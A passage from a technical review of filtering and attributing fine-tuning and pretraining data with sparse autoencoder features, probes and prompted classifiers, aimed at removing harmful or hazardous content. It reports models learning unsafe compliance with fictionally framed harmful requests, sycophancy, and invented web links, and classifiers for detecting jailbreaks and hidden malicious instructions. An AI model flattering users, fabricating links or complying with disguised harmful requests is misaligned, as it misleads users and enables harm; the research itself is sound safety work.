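They also used SAE features to group the training examples and measured the influence of each group. For a test answer encouraging violent revenge, ordinary influence functions ranked features for legal terms, tax relief and cooking highly, while Concept Influence favored features for slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. Removing the groups that Concept Influence ranked highest reduced the evil rating more. A developer should still read these groups before deleting them, since a feature for the history of slavery also fires on harmless historical writing.

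All four datasets contain deliberately flawed examples, so Kowal and colleagues also tried OpenAssistant, a public collection of more than 10,000 conversation trees written by volunteers, 2% to 3% of it toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67, and its evil rating from about 0.5 to 2.3. The vector filter did best on this dataset. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of examples that it ranked safest also gave an instruction score of 67, with an evil rating of 0.8. The difference in evil ratings is small on a scale of 100, and most of the discarded conversations evidently added nothing to the instruction score. Kowal and colleagues recommend the shortcuts when the training data resembles the situations of concern, and the slower gradient methods when it doesn't.

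### Tracing a behavior back to preference pairs

Developers also fine-tune models on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The model learns from the difference between the two answers, so a label for either answer alone can miss what the model will learn.

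In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri adapt persona vectors to such pairs. After DPO, the open model OLMo 2 7B complied with some harmful requests it had previously refused, but only when the request came with a formatting instruction such as a word limit. Xiao and Aranguri collected 150 of these requests and averaged the difference in activations between the new, compliant answers and the old refusals. They then ranked all 378,000 training pairs by how closely the difference in activations between the chosen and rejected answers matched this direction. In the top-ranked pairs, the chosen answer complied with an explicit or abusive request and the rejected answer declined it.

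Repeating DPO without the 30,000 pairs the probe ranked highest reduced the harmful behavior by 63% and didn't lower scores in math or instruction following. Ranking by a judge model or by gradients reduced it less, although both did better than the probe when only a few pairs were removed. Scoring the dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with gradients and $500 with the judge. Removing all the pairs from the four worst of the 20 models that had written the answers reduced the harmful behavior more, by 84%.

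This method requires a model that already misbehaves, because the direction comes from that model's answers. Developers can therefore use it to clean the data for a successor, but not to predict the misbehavior before the first training run.

### Predicting what preference data will teach

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, use SAE features to make that prediction without naming a behavior first. They studied Dolci, a dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs that the research institute Ai2 released publicly and used to train its OLMo 3 models. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci's ordinary fine-tuning data, trained an SAE with about 65,000 features on the resulting model, and ran both answers of every preference pair through the SAE.

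Single SAE features are often too narrow to describe a behavior, so Bhalla and colleagues grouped features that tend to fire together into 814 clusters. Let $c_{i,g}$ be the share of tokens in the chosen answer of pair $i$ on which feature $g$ fires, and $r_{i,g}$ the same share for the rejected answer. The score of the pair on feature cluster $R_m$ is

$$u_{i,m} = \frac{1}{|R_m|}\sum_{g \in R_m}\left(\mathbf{1}\{c_{i,g} > 0.01\} - \mathbf{1}\{r_{i,g} > 0.01\}\right)$$

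where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose a cluster for refusals has ten features. If one of them passes the threshold only in the chosen answer and six only in the rejected one, the score is $(1-6)/10 = -0.5$, so the pair favors complying.

Bhalla and colleagues then sorted the pairs into 512 groups by subject. The sorting uses the features active in either answer and ignores which answer they came from. Otherwise the groups would have the preference built into them, and a test for it would be circular. For each group $B_k$ and feature cluster $R_m$, the predicted lesson is

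$$\Delta_{k,m} = \text{mean of } u_{i,m} \text{ inside } B_k - \text{mean of } u_{i,m} \text{ outside } B_k$$

The outside average is there because chosen answers may be longer, which would make many features fire more often on them throughout the dataset. Bhalla and colleagues also discarded any effect whose sign differed between two halves of the data.

To check the predictions, they had the model answer prompts from Dolci before and after DPO and measured how much each feature cluster had changed. The predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in the observed changes ($R^2$ = 0.9). A second version of the method, which starts from clusters of prompt features and looks for changes specific to one kind of prompt, had an $R^2$ of 0.58. Many of these prompt clusters cover only about 0.1% of the data, which may be too little to change the model noticeably.

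The 0.9 figure comes from a fairly easy test, since the prompts came from the training dataset and the same SAE measured both the prediction and the outcome. A developer can't infer from it how the model will behave on new kinds of prompts. But Bhalla and colleagues also used the method to find groups of pairs in Dolci that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests. Standard tests that don't use the SAE confirmed that models became more willing to answer harmful requests after DPO on Dolci.

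In many of these pairs, the prompt uses fiction as an excuse for a harmful request. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a shorter account of the same research, describes a prompt in which a rogue AI in a lawless fictional world has to find a dealer for an illegal substance. The chosen answer plays along, and the rejected one refuses. After DPO, the model also tried to help with a question about illegally converting a handgun to automatic fire, supposedly for a thriller. Ai2 (2026) has since described the same problem in its own dataset, and notes that publishing the individual pairs made the problem possible to trace.

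Other findings were stranger. The model learned to praise users for nonsensical theories of physics, to add invented web links to answers on sensitive subjects, and to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. Developers might think to test for unsafe compliance, but hardly any would have tested for this kind of fan fiction.

### Why filtering can block a lesson but can't teach one

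Once a developer has found the unsafe pairs, the obvious step is to remove them. Bhalla and colleagues compare this with changing the training reward, using a standard result about preference training. If $\pi_0(y|x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ before training, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward implied by the preference pairs, the ideal trained model gives it with probability

$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_0(y|x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

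where a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to where it started. Suppose the reward includes a term $w \cdot s(x,y)$, where $s$ measures compliance with a harmful request and the pairs have made $w$ equal to 2. A perfect filter removes every pair that contributes to this term, so $w$ falls to 0. The exponential then no longer favors compliance, but it doesn't favor refusal either, and the model refuses about as often as it did before training.

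Reward shaping subtracts the feature's score from the reward directly:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, s(x,y)$$

With $\lambda = 5$, the weight on compliance becomes $2 - 5 = -3$, so training now pushes the model toward refusing, more strongly than anything in the dataset did. In tests on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. But when Bhalla and colleagues used the same method to make a model more playful, its score on general benchmarks fell roughly in proportion to $\lambda$.

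Filtering can still strengthen a behavior if the remaining data already favors it. Some OLMo 2 preference pairs rewarded compliance and others rewarded refusal, so removing the first kind gives the second more weight. A developer can go further by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in the flagged pairs, so that they reward refusal too. When Xiao and Aranguri did this to their 30,000 highest-ranked pairs, the harmful behavior fell by 78%, compared with 63% from filtering, with a small loss in math performance. Tice and colleagues similarly found that adding examples of well-behaved AI to pretraining data had a larger effect than filtering out text about AI.

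### Behaviors that come back after filtering

Bhalla and colleagues had much less success with the behaviors tied to one kind of prompt. For physics flattery, the fan fiction, invented links and recognizing which benchmark a question comes from, they report the best result from any of their methods. All four behaviors declined on average, but only the decline in invented links was statistically reliable, and it was partial. After they removed the preference pairs that matched the fan fiction, the model still became somewhat more likely to write it. They then found a much larger group of similar examples in the earlier fine-tuning data, so the preference pairs may only have strengthened a behavior the model had already learned.

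Sycophancy is a harder case. Bhalla and colleagues saw little overall change in it after DPO on Dolci, and found few clearly sycophantic pairs apart from those about physics. Two months later, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* that DPO on the same dataset raised the sycophancy of OLMo-3-7B from 12% to 32%, measured by how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The rate also more than doubled when they used Dolci to train Tülu-3-8B, which is built on the same Llama model that Bhalla and colleagues used. The results therefore probably differ because the two groups tested sycophancy differently.

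Dolci contains hardly any conversations of the kind that Blank and colleagues tested. Only 11 of its pairs have a user correcting a fact, and none of these shows the model wrongly giving in. The sycophancy seems to come from which models wrote the answers. In half of the dataset, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen answers and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected ones. The larger model is 22.5 times as sycophantic on this test. Training on this half alone gave a sycophancy rate of 35%, compared with 0.6% when the chosen and rejected answers were swapped.

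Blank and colleagues trained 15 models on answers written by different pairs of models. The trained model's sycophancy rate was predicted by $\ln(s_C/s_R)$ with an $R^2$ of 0.76, where $s_C$ and $s_R$ are the sycophancy rates of the models that wrote the chosen and rejected answers. Scoring the answers was much less useful. Sycophancy barely fell when they ranked the answer pairs with Xiao and Aranguri's method and removed up to 60,000 of them. Apparently each pair contributes only slightly to sycophancy, so no small group is responsible for it. A developer would do better to test the models that write the answers than to label the answers.

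Behaviors learned from ordinary fine-tuning data can be just as hard to remove by filtering. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned an early version of OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples and picked seven behaviors that appeared afterwards, such as using bold type, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the examples with probes, a judge model, changes in activations and an influence function, removed the top 10% or 25%, and repeated the fine-tuning. For most of the behaviors, none of the rankings clearly worked better than removing examples at random. About 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with a word such as "feelings", yet removing 10% of the dataset didn't make the model tell users that their feelings are valid any less often.

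The same methods had worked on an easier problem. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. For each method, they removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest, retrained the model, and measured how often it gave misaligned answers.

| Ranking method | Harmful examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0% | 18.7% |
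| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| Influence function | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Change in activations | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Judge model | 97.3% | 0.0% |

The influence function found more of the harmful examples than the activation method did, but removing the examples it flagged helped much less, apparently because some harmful examples do more damage than others.

Rosser and Lee suspect that OLMo 3 did not learn most of the seven habits from particular examples. The model had already seen a lot of chatbot-style text before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning may bring out an assistant character that has these habits. In support of this, all the habits except refusal also appeared, some more weakly, when they fine-tuned the model on coding or reasoning problems alone. They used a small sample of the data and a lightweight form of fine-tuning, so a full training run could give different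 results.

Refusal was also the only habit their filters clearly reduced, and adding the removed examples to a coding-only dataset brought it back. This fits the other results, since unsafe compliance was also the behavior that Xiao and Aranguri could trace to particular pairs. A developer should therefore retrain on a small scale before relying on a feature-based filter for fine-tuning data, and compare the result with that of removing the same number of random examples.

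### Selecting data for capability

The same scores can help a developer choose which examples to keep. *From Insight to Action* (Shi, Wu et al., 2026) looked for SAE features that fire on most math problems and make a model better at solving them when amplified, then selected the training examples that activated these features most. Gemma-2-2B solved 37.8% of test problems after training on the selected half of a math dataset, compared with 32.2% after training on all of it. The gain was under one percentage point for two larger models. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (Jing, Dai et al., 2026) used SAEs from small models to select, order and group problems for reinforcement learning. This raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average math accuracy from 49.5% to 52.6%, and the model reached a set target in 42% fewer training steps. *Follow the Features* (Swift and Psounis, 2026) picked 100 examples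 from the instruction dataset Alpaca by how strongly they express its most prominent features. Qwen 3 8B scored 1.59 points higher on a combined measure of answer quality and benchmark results after training on these examples than after training on the full dataset. However, the full dataset gave better benchmark results, and two selection methods that don't use SAEs had higher combined scores.

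## Are features more accurate labelers than probes or prompted models?

Features are usually not more accurate labelers than probes or prompted models. If a developer can name the concept and has some labeled examples of it, a probe on raw activations is generally at least as accurate as SAE features. Prompting a good language model can work about as well as a probe but costs more over a large corpus. Features do worst when the developer picks them by their written descriptions alone.

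Most of the comparisons below are between an ordinary probe and an SAE probe, which is a linear classifier fitted to the activations of many SAE features rather than just one. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a classifier gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier. A classifier with a high AUC can still have poor precision when harmful text is rare. For example, a classifier with an AUC of 0.98 might catch 90% of harmful passages and flag 5% of harmless ones. If 1% of the passages in the corpus are harmful, about 85% of those it flags are harmless.

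### Anthropic's classifiers for bioweapon prompts

In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained probes on SAE features and on raw activations to tell harmful prompts about bioweapons from harmless ones. They described the work as preliminary. The training prompts were synthetic, and the two kinds of probe performed about equally on most test sets. The SAE probes did slightly better on synthetic prompts if they used each feature's maximum over the whole prompt, while the raw-activation probes did slightly better on human-written prompts.

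The SAE probe had a clearer lead on prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in base64, which writes data as a string of letters and digits. Its AUC was 0.96, compared with 0.90 for raw activations. However, 90% of this SAE's training data was about biology. Adding biology text to an SAE's training data improved the SAE probe on every test set except the human one, so a developer with a general-purpose SAE shouldn't expect the same lead.

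The features also helped Bricken and colleagues find a flaw in the training data. One feature that counted strongly toward "harmless" fired on instructions for formatting academic papers. Such instructions have nothing to do with harm, but in the synthetic data they appeared mostly with harmless prompts. When the researchers added similar instructions to 300 harmful prompts, both probes rated almost all of them harmless. The raw-activation probe had learned the same false rule, but its weights were much harder to interpret. Phrases the researchers found by studying its largest weights did not fool either probe very often.

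Removing the feature and retraining lowered the SAE probe's scores on several test sets, probably because these sets contained the same flaw. A developer who looked only at the scores would have kept the feature.

### A comparison on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader test in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, with 113 yes-or-no tasks such as recognizing ungrammatical sentences or the names of basketball players. For each task, they fitted a linear classifier to the SAE features, usually 16 or 128, whose average activation differed most between the two classes. They compared these SAE probes with five standard methods applied to the raw activations of Gemma 2 9B.

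In practice, a developer would try several methods and keep the one that did best on validation data. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore measured whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the test score. With up to 1,024 training examples per task, an SAE probe did best on validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes lowered the average test score slightly.

SAE probes gave no average advantage when training data was poor, whether there were as few as two training examples, one class was much rarer than the other, or up to half of the training labels were flipped. An advantage seemed plausible because a small set of ready-made concepts leaves the classifier less to learn.

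Features often did worse than ordinary probes when the test text differed from the training text. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it didn't fire on the French phrase at all. Bricken and colleagues found the opposite with translated prompts. The difference may be due to their biology-heavy SAE or to their task, since a classifier for harmful biology can use many features, while one for "living room" relies mostly on a single feature.

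Features did have an advantage on one dataset with wrong labels. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models vote on whether sentences from a standard grammar dataset were correct, and the vote contradicted 25% of the original labels. On those sentences, a single feature for ungrammatical text matched the vote more often than either kind of probe, both trained on the original labels. Over the whole test set, though, all three were about equally accurate.

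### How pooling changes the result

Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token of each text in their main tests, whereas Bricken and colleagues got their best results for features by taking the maximum over all tokens. To see how much this mattered, Kantamneni and colleagues repeated the comparison with different kinds of pooling on 60 datasets.

| What the SAE probe uses | What the raw-activation probe uses | Share of datasets on which the SAE probe wins |
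|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Maximum over tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Better of the two | Better of last token and attention pooling | 8.7% |

Taking the maximum suits SAE features because each one is meant to represent one concept, so its maximum shows whether that concept appears anywhere in the text. It works poorly for raw activations because each entry mixes several concepts, and combining the largest entries from different tokens gives a vector that describes none of those tokens. Bricken and colleagues pooled raw activations this way, which may have made their features look better by comparison.

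Attention pooling is a fairer choice for raw activations. The probe learns two lists of weights, $\mathbf{q}$ for which tokens to look at and $\mathbf{v}$ for what to look for:

$$\text{score} = \sum_t \alpha_t\, (\mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{x}_t), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{\mathbf{q} \cdot \mathbf{x}_t}}{\sum_s e^{\mathbf{q} \cdot \mathbf{x}_s}}$$

The best-known favorable result for features lacks this comparison. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, classified jailbreak attempts, harmful prompts and toxic comments with SAEs for Gemma 2. They added up each feature's activations over all tokens and recorded only whether the total was above 1. A linear classifier on these yes-or-no values reached an F1 above 0.8, averaged over both classes, and beat both a last-token probe and a classifier based on word frequencies.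 It did best when trained and tested on the same language, and its scores fell moderately when it was trained only on English.

In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) also found that SAE probes beat ordinary probes on GPT-4o, using an SAE with about 512,000 features. They didn't compare them with an attention-pooled probe either. But in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) warn against attributing the whole disagreement to pooling. The studies also differ in their models, data, feature selection and classifiers, and nobody has varied these one at a time.

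### Choosing a single feature by its description

A developer who searches a dictionary for "fraud" and uses the feature that comes up has no trained classifier to correct a bad choice. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested this way of using features in *AxBench*. They took 500 feature descriptions for each of four SAEs and had GPT-4o mini write texts that did or didn't contain the concept described. Each concept had 144 training examples, half of them positive, and about 72 test examples. To make the test harder, some of the negative test examples used a related word in a different sense.

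| Method | Mean AUC |
|---|---|
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| Prompted language model | 0.929 |
| SAE feature chosen with the labeled examples | 0.917 |
| Word counts | 0.914 |
| SAE feature that came with the description | 0.695 |

The method in the top row produces persona vectors. Wu and colleagues also scored the methods by F1 after adding harmless examples until only about 1% of all examples were positive, and the ranking hardly changed.

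The concepts came from the SAE's own descriptions, which should have favored the features. But the feature that came with a description detected that concept poorly. Choosing a feature by how well it separated the labeled examples closed about nine tenths of the gap to the linear probe, so bad descriptions seem to account for most of the gap. Wu and colleagues also blame the descriptions in part, because the descriptions tend to name particular words instead of broader ideas.

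Word counts did almost as well as the best features, which suggests that vocabulary alone was often enough to identify the concept in the synthetic texts. The better methods could differ more on real documents.

### How often descriptions are wrong

Kim and colleagues had three experts examine the 16,384 features of an SAE at layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B, the same model, layer and dictionary size that Rathi and Radford used to label medical text. By their estimates, only 45% to 51% of the features had a description that fit. For another 43% to 46%, the texts that activated the feature had no clear pattern, so a better description would not help.

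These figures are rough because each expert gave a final verdict on only about 100 features, and a classifier extended their judgments to the rest with many mistakes. Still, the experts caught most of the incoherent features they were shown, while a rule based on automatic scores passed 58% of such features as well described. Rathi and Radford also selected features by an automatic score, though with a strict cut-off. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite another reason to be cautious about automatic scores. In several tests, the scores were similar for SAEs trained on normal models and SAEs trained on models with random weights.

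Wrong descriptions can also hide useful features. In Kantamneni and colleagues' tests, one feature recognized places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so a developer searching descriptions for Italy would not have found it. If a description instead names the right concept but the feature responds to something else, the developer adds a labeling function that votes on the wrong texts. A developer can catch both mistakes by testing features on labeled examples, including negative examples that resemble the concept.

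Once the developer has labeled examples, though, training a probe takes little more work. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam using 1 to 10 spam emails. Using 1,750 ordinary emails as negative examples, rather than matching the number of spam emails, raised the average AUC of the five best probes by 0.045. Doubling the spam examples with text written by GPT-4o mini helped about as much as doubling the real ones, but adding 10 or 20 times as many generated examples made the probes worse. Spam is an easy concept, so subtler kinds of harm may need more examples.

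### Text from an unfamiliar source

A pretraining corpus contains text from many sources that the labeled examples don't cover. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much this matters for detecting prompts that attack a model or ask it for harmful help. Fomin collected 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts, merged two that were nearly alike, and tested each classifier on datasets it hadn't been trained on.

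On Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary probe had an AUC of 0.996 on new examples from familiar datasets and 0.912 on unfamiliar datasets, where the SAE probe had only 0.838. With the standard threshold, however, the SAE probe was more accurate than the ordinary probe on 9 of the 17 datasets. Its average was low mainly because it failed on a few large ones, including one where it was right 26% of the time and the ordinary probe 63%. On Gemma-3-27B, the SAE probe had an average accuracy of 76%, compared with 68% for the ordinary probe. Whether features or raw activations work better can therefore depend on the model and the data, so a developer needs to test both on unfamiliar sources.

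SAE probes can learn to recognize the source of a text instead of its content. Fomin looked at the 50 features with the most weight in each SAE probe and retrained the probe without each dataset in turn. For 28% of these features on Llama and 44% on Gemma, leaving out one of the datasets at least halved the feature's weight or reversed its sign. These features apparently helped only because they were common in a particular dataset. But removing the 14 features of this kind on Llama barely changed the AUC, because other features carried the same information.

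### Having a language model read the text

The best-documented filter of this kind doesn't use internal features. Chen, Tucker and colleagues wanted to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data of Anthropic's models (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025). Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a written set of rules, identified harmful test documents with an F1 of 0.96. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labeled examples, scored 0.94. They used the smaller model because running Sonnet on the whole corpus would have been too expensive.

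They then trained models from scratch with and without the filter. At the threshold they chose, filtering lowered the score on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing:

$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} \approx 0.33$$

General knowledge, science, code, math and prose showed no significant drop.

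The F1 scores predicted filtering performance poorly. Chen and colleagues had no labeled documents, so they tested the classifiers on answers that language models wrote to harmful and harmless exam questions. When they added prompted Sonnet to the real filter as a second step, the filter performed worse than the small model alone, and hazardous knowledge rose slightly. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. The experiment didn't include SAE features, so the closest comparison is still Rathi and Radford's, in which Claude's labels worked almost as well as SAE labels.

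Prompted models are also sensitive to wording. Fomin used four prompts to ask Llama-3.1-8B to find malicious instructions hidden in material such as emails. Depending on the prompt, the model caught 11% to 93% of these instructions, but the prompt that caught the most also flagged 19% of harmless texts. With the best usable prompt, the model caught 46%, while a probe on the same model caught 68% at the same rate of false alarms. Llama-3.1-8B is a small model from 2024, and current models would probably do much better.

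Tillman and Mossing combined prompting with probing. They put a question after the passage, such as whether it contained violence, and trained a probe on the activations at the end of the prompt instead of using the model's yes-or-no answer. This worked better than an ordinary probe, especially with little training data, and with enough data it also worked better than asking the model directly. Because the question comes last, the model can process the passage once and reuse that work for several questions. This takes less compute than separate prompts, but still more than a probe on activations the developer already has.

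### Are features better for finding unknown concepts?

Peng and colleagues distinguish detecting known concepts from finding unknown ones, which could explain the mixed results. An SAE's output contains only information that is already in the raw activations, and it loses some of that information. A classifier with enough examples of a known concept should therefore do at least as well on the raw activations as on the SAE's output.

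Two tests from 2026 support the claim about known concepts. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial activations built from known features, so the correct labels are certain. Ordinary probes trained on more than a million labeled examples had an average F1 of 0.974, while the best SAE reached about 0.88. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), SAE probes only matched ordinary probes on eight real text-classification datasets, with both averaging 92.21. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that features have done well on some known concepts, especially when cost matters, and Fomin's result on Gemma is another exception.

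Fewer studies have tested unknown concepts. Jiang and colleagues hid 10 texts with odd combinations of traits, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. They found the combinations by searching for SAE features that fire together, while a language model found them only some of the time, depending on the order of the texts. But to compare the outputs of different models, Jiang and colleagues first had to rewrite the descriptions of the 200 most relevant features, so this use of features also depends on good descriptions.

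An ordinary probe can sometimes reveal an unexpected pattern too. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT writing, Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that one of the most useful SAE features fired on punctuation. The ChatGPT texts ended with a period more often, so a classifier could tell the two apart without learning anything about style. They later ran a probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it also responded most to punctuation, so they could have reached the same conclusion without the SAE. SAEs still have a practical advantage because they separate several patterns at once, while a probe combines everything it has learned into one score.

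For labeling, the distinction between known and unknown concepts matters mostly at the start. Once a developer has used a feature to discover an unexpected kind of harmful text, they can name it, collect examples and train a probe to find the rest.

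## Which harmful data do features fail to flag?

Features fail to flag harmful data in four situations. The predecessor may not represent the harmful concept, or it may represent the concept while the SAE has no feature for it. The harm may lie in a whole document or argument, while features respond to single tokens. Or the text may show no sign of what a model will learn from it. In each case no feature fires, so the developer never gets the first examples needed to train a better probe.

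### Why silence is not evidence of safety

Suppose a corpus has 100,000 documents, 1,000 of them harmful. A developer picks 20 high-precision features and removes every document that activates at least one of them.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| At least one feature fires (removed) | 700 | 37 |
| No feature fires (kept) | 300 | 98,963 |

Of the documents the filter removes, 95% are harmful, but the successor still trains on 300 of the harmful documents, or 30%. The filter's precision would still be 95% if it had missed 3,000, so the developer has to label a sample of the kept documents to estimate what the features missed.

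Adding features helps only if they fire on different documents. If each of the 20 features caught about 5.8% of the harmful documents, independently of the others, they would together miss

$$0.942^{20} \approx 0.30$$

and 20 more features of the same kind would lower this to $0.942^{40} \approx 0.09$. But suppose the 700 removed documents are all about fraud, and the other 300 explain how to make a drug for which the dictionary has no feature. Another 20 fraud features would then find none of the 300.

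A document on which no feature fires is less likely to be harmful than a random one, at 0.3% instead of 1%. This is only an average over all subjects, though. For a chemistry text, the odds of harm after seeing no activation are

$$\frac{P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{silent})}{P(\text{harmless} \mid \text{silent})} = \frac{P(\text{silent} \mid \text{harmful})}{P(\text{silent} \mid \text{harmless})} \times \frac{P(\text{harmful})}{P(\text{harmless})}$$

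The fraud features don't activate on either harmful or harmless chemistry, so the first factor on the right is 1 and the odds don't change.

### Concepts the predecessor does not represent

Neither an SAE feature nor a probe can detect a concept that is missing from the predecessor's activations. Concepts are most likely to be missing if they involve malware or drugs that appeared after the predecessor's training data ended, languages it barely learned, or skills beyond its ability. For example, a weak predecessor may process code with a subtle security flaw the same way as sound code.

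Filtering can also cause this gap. Probes on Rathi and Radford's token-filtered models distinguished medical topics poorly, so a model whose training data was filtered to remove a subject may be poor at labeling data on that subject later.

Little direct evidence shows how often features miss harmful data, but a developer can test for this on a known kind of harm. If a probe trained on plenty of labeled examples can't separate harmful text from similar harmless text, the predecessor probably doesn't represent the difference in a usable way at that layer. Trying other layers or a more capable predecessor may help. If the probe can separate the two kinds of text but no feature can, the problem is the SAE.

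### Concepts missing from the dictionary

Templeton and colleagues found that their SAEs lacked features for many concepts their model had learned. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but even the largest SAE, with 34 million features, covered only about 60% of them. To check a concept, they ran its name through the model and took the five features most active on the last token. Claude described these features, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept.

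Whether a concept gets its own feature depends largely on how often it appears in the training data. Templeton and colleagues counted mentions of 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of getting a feature at a frequency slightly below

$$\frac{1}{\text{number of features that ever fire}}$$

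Only about 12 million of the largest dictionary's features ever fire, so a concept has to appear roughly once every 12 million tokens to get its own feature. That is about 8,000 mentions in a corpus of 100 billion tokens. A dangerous laboratory technique mentioned 100 times in that corpus appears once in a billion tokens, and would need a dictionary with about a billion working features, some 80 times as many. Templeton and colleagues expect the amount of text needed to train the SAE to grow in proportion.

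Most public dictionaries are far smaller. If the same rule held for the dictionary of about 16,000 features that Rathi and Radford used, a concept would have to appear about once every 16,000 tokens. Medicine as a whole is much more common than that, but a particular toxin is not. Their success with medicine is therefore weak evidence that the method would work for rarer subjects.

Features that never fire also make a dictionary smaller than it looks. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) explain in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* that ReLU has a slope of zero for negative inputs, so a feature whose input is negative on every token gets no training signal to revive it. In their tests on artificial data with very similar concept directions, more than 95% of a Top-k SAE's features died. A different penalty reduced this to about 41%. They left out the methods developers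 normally add to revive dead features, so the losses in practice should be smaller.

A concept can sometimes be detected even if it has no dedicated feature. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Similarly, a feature for poisons and one for laboratory procedures might together identify instructions for making a toxin, though either alone would also fire on much harmless text. A developer needs labeled examples to find such combinations.

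### What the SAE fails to reconstruct

The features also miss any information in the reconstruction error, $\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studied this error in SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. A linear map from the original activations predicted about half of the error, though the share varied from 15% to 72% between SAEs.

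The predictable part of the lost information seems to include concepts the SAE has not yet learned features for, and it shrinks as dictionaries grow. The rest stayed roughly constant in the middle layers across dictionaries with the same number of active features per token. When Engels and colleagues trained SAEs on the rest, the features were less interpretable, so this part may not consist of missing concepts at all. A larger dictionary would therefore recover some of the lost information but probably not all of it.

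Larger SAEs also had high reconstruction error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones, so a developer could send passages with unusually high error to a prompted model for a second check. But low error wouldn't show that a passage is safe, because a rare concept may account for only a small part of the activations.

Features are worst at capturing rare safety concepts, because a feature for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens hardly lowers the average error compared with a feature for a common phrase.

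### Training an SAE on harmful text

One remedy is to train the SAE on data in which the rare concepts are common. *Safe-SAIL* (Weng, Zheng et al., 2026) trained SAEs for the small model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on questions and answers about pornography, politics, violence and terrorism. The published collection describes 1,758 safety-related features.

To find these features, they used 10,000 pairs of queries. One query in each pair contained a risky concept, and a language model had rewritten the other to leave the concept out while changing as little else as possible. Weng and colleagues looked for features that fired on many of the risky queries and few of the rewritten ones. For feature $k$ and $n$ pairs, they measured

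$$\text{freq}_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} C_{i,k}\,(1 - D_{i,k})$$

where $C_{i,k}$ is 1 if the feature fires on the risky query and $D_{i,k}$ is 1 if it fires on the rewritten one. The number of features with a value above 0.25 turned out to be a good guide to how many safety features an SAE would yield. A developer can therefore compare SAEs before paying for descriptions.

The table compares five SAEs at the same place in the model, each with 20,480 features.

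| Features active per token | Reconstruction error | Safety features found |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0346 | 366 |
| 200 | 0.0191 | 1,160 |
| 500 | 0.0125 | 775 |
| 1,000 | 0.0061 | 264 |
| 2,000 | 0.0004 | 0 |

The SAE with the lowest reconstruction error had no safety features. Weng and colleagues explain that safety concepts take up only a small part of what the model represents, and that fewer features are devoted to that part as more features are active at once. Location mattered too, since an SAE on the residual stream of the same layer, with 200 active features, had 505 safety features instead of 1,160. A developer who picks an SAE for its low reconstruction error may therefore get one that is bad at labeling harm.

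These counts don't show what share of harmful documents the features would flag. The descriptions were also weak. When a language model used them to predict where the 1,160 features would fire, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.29 with the actual activations.

A developer can also keep a general SAE and train a small second one on its reconstruction error, using only text from the subject of interest:

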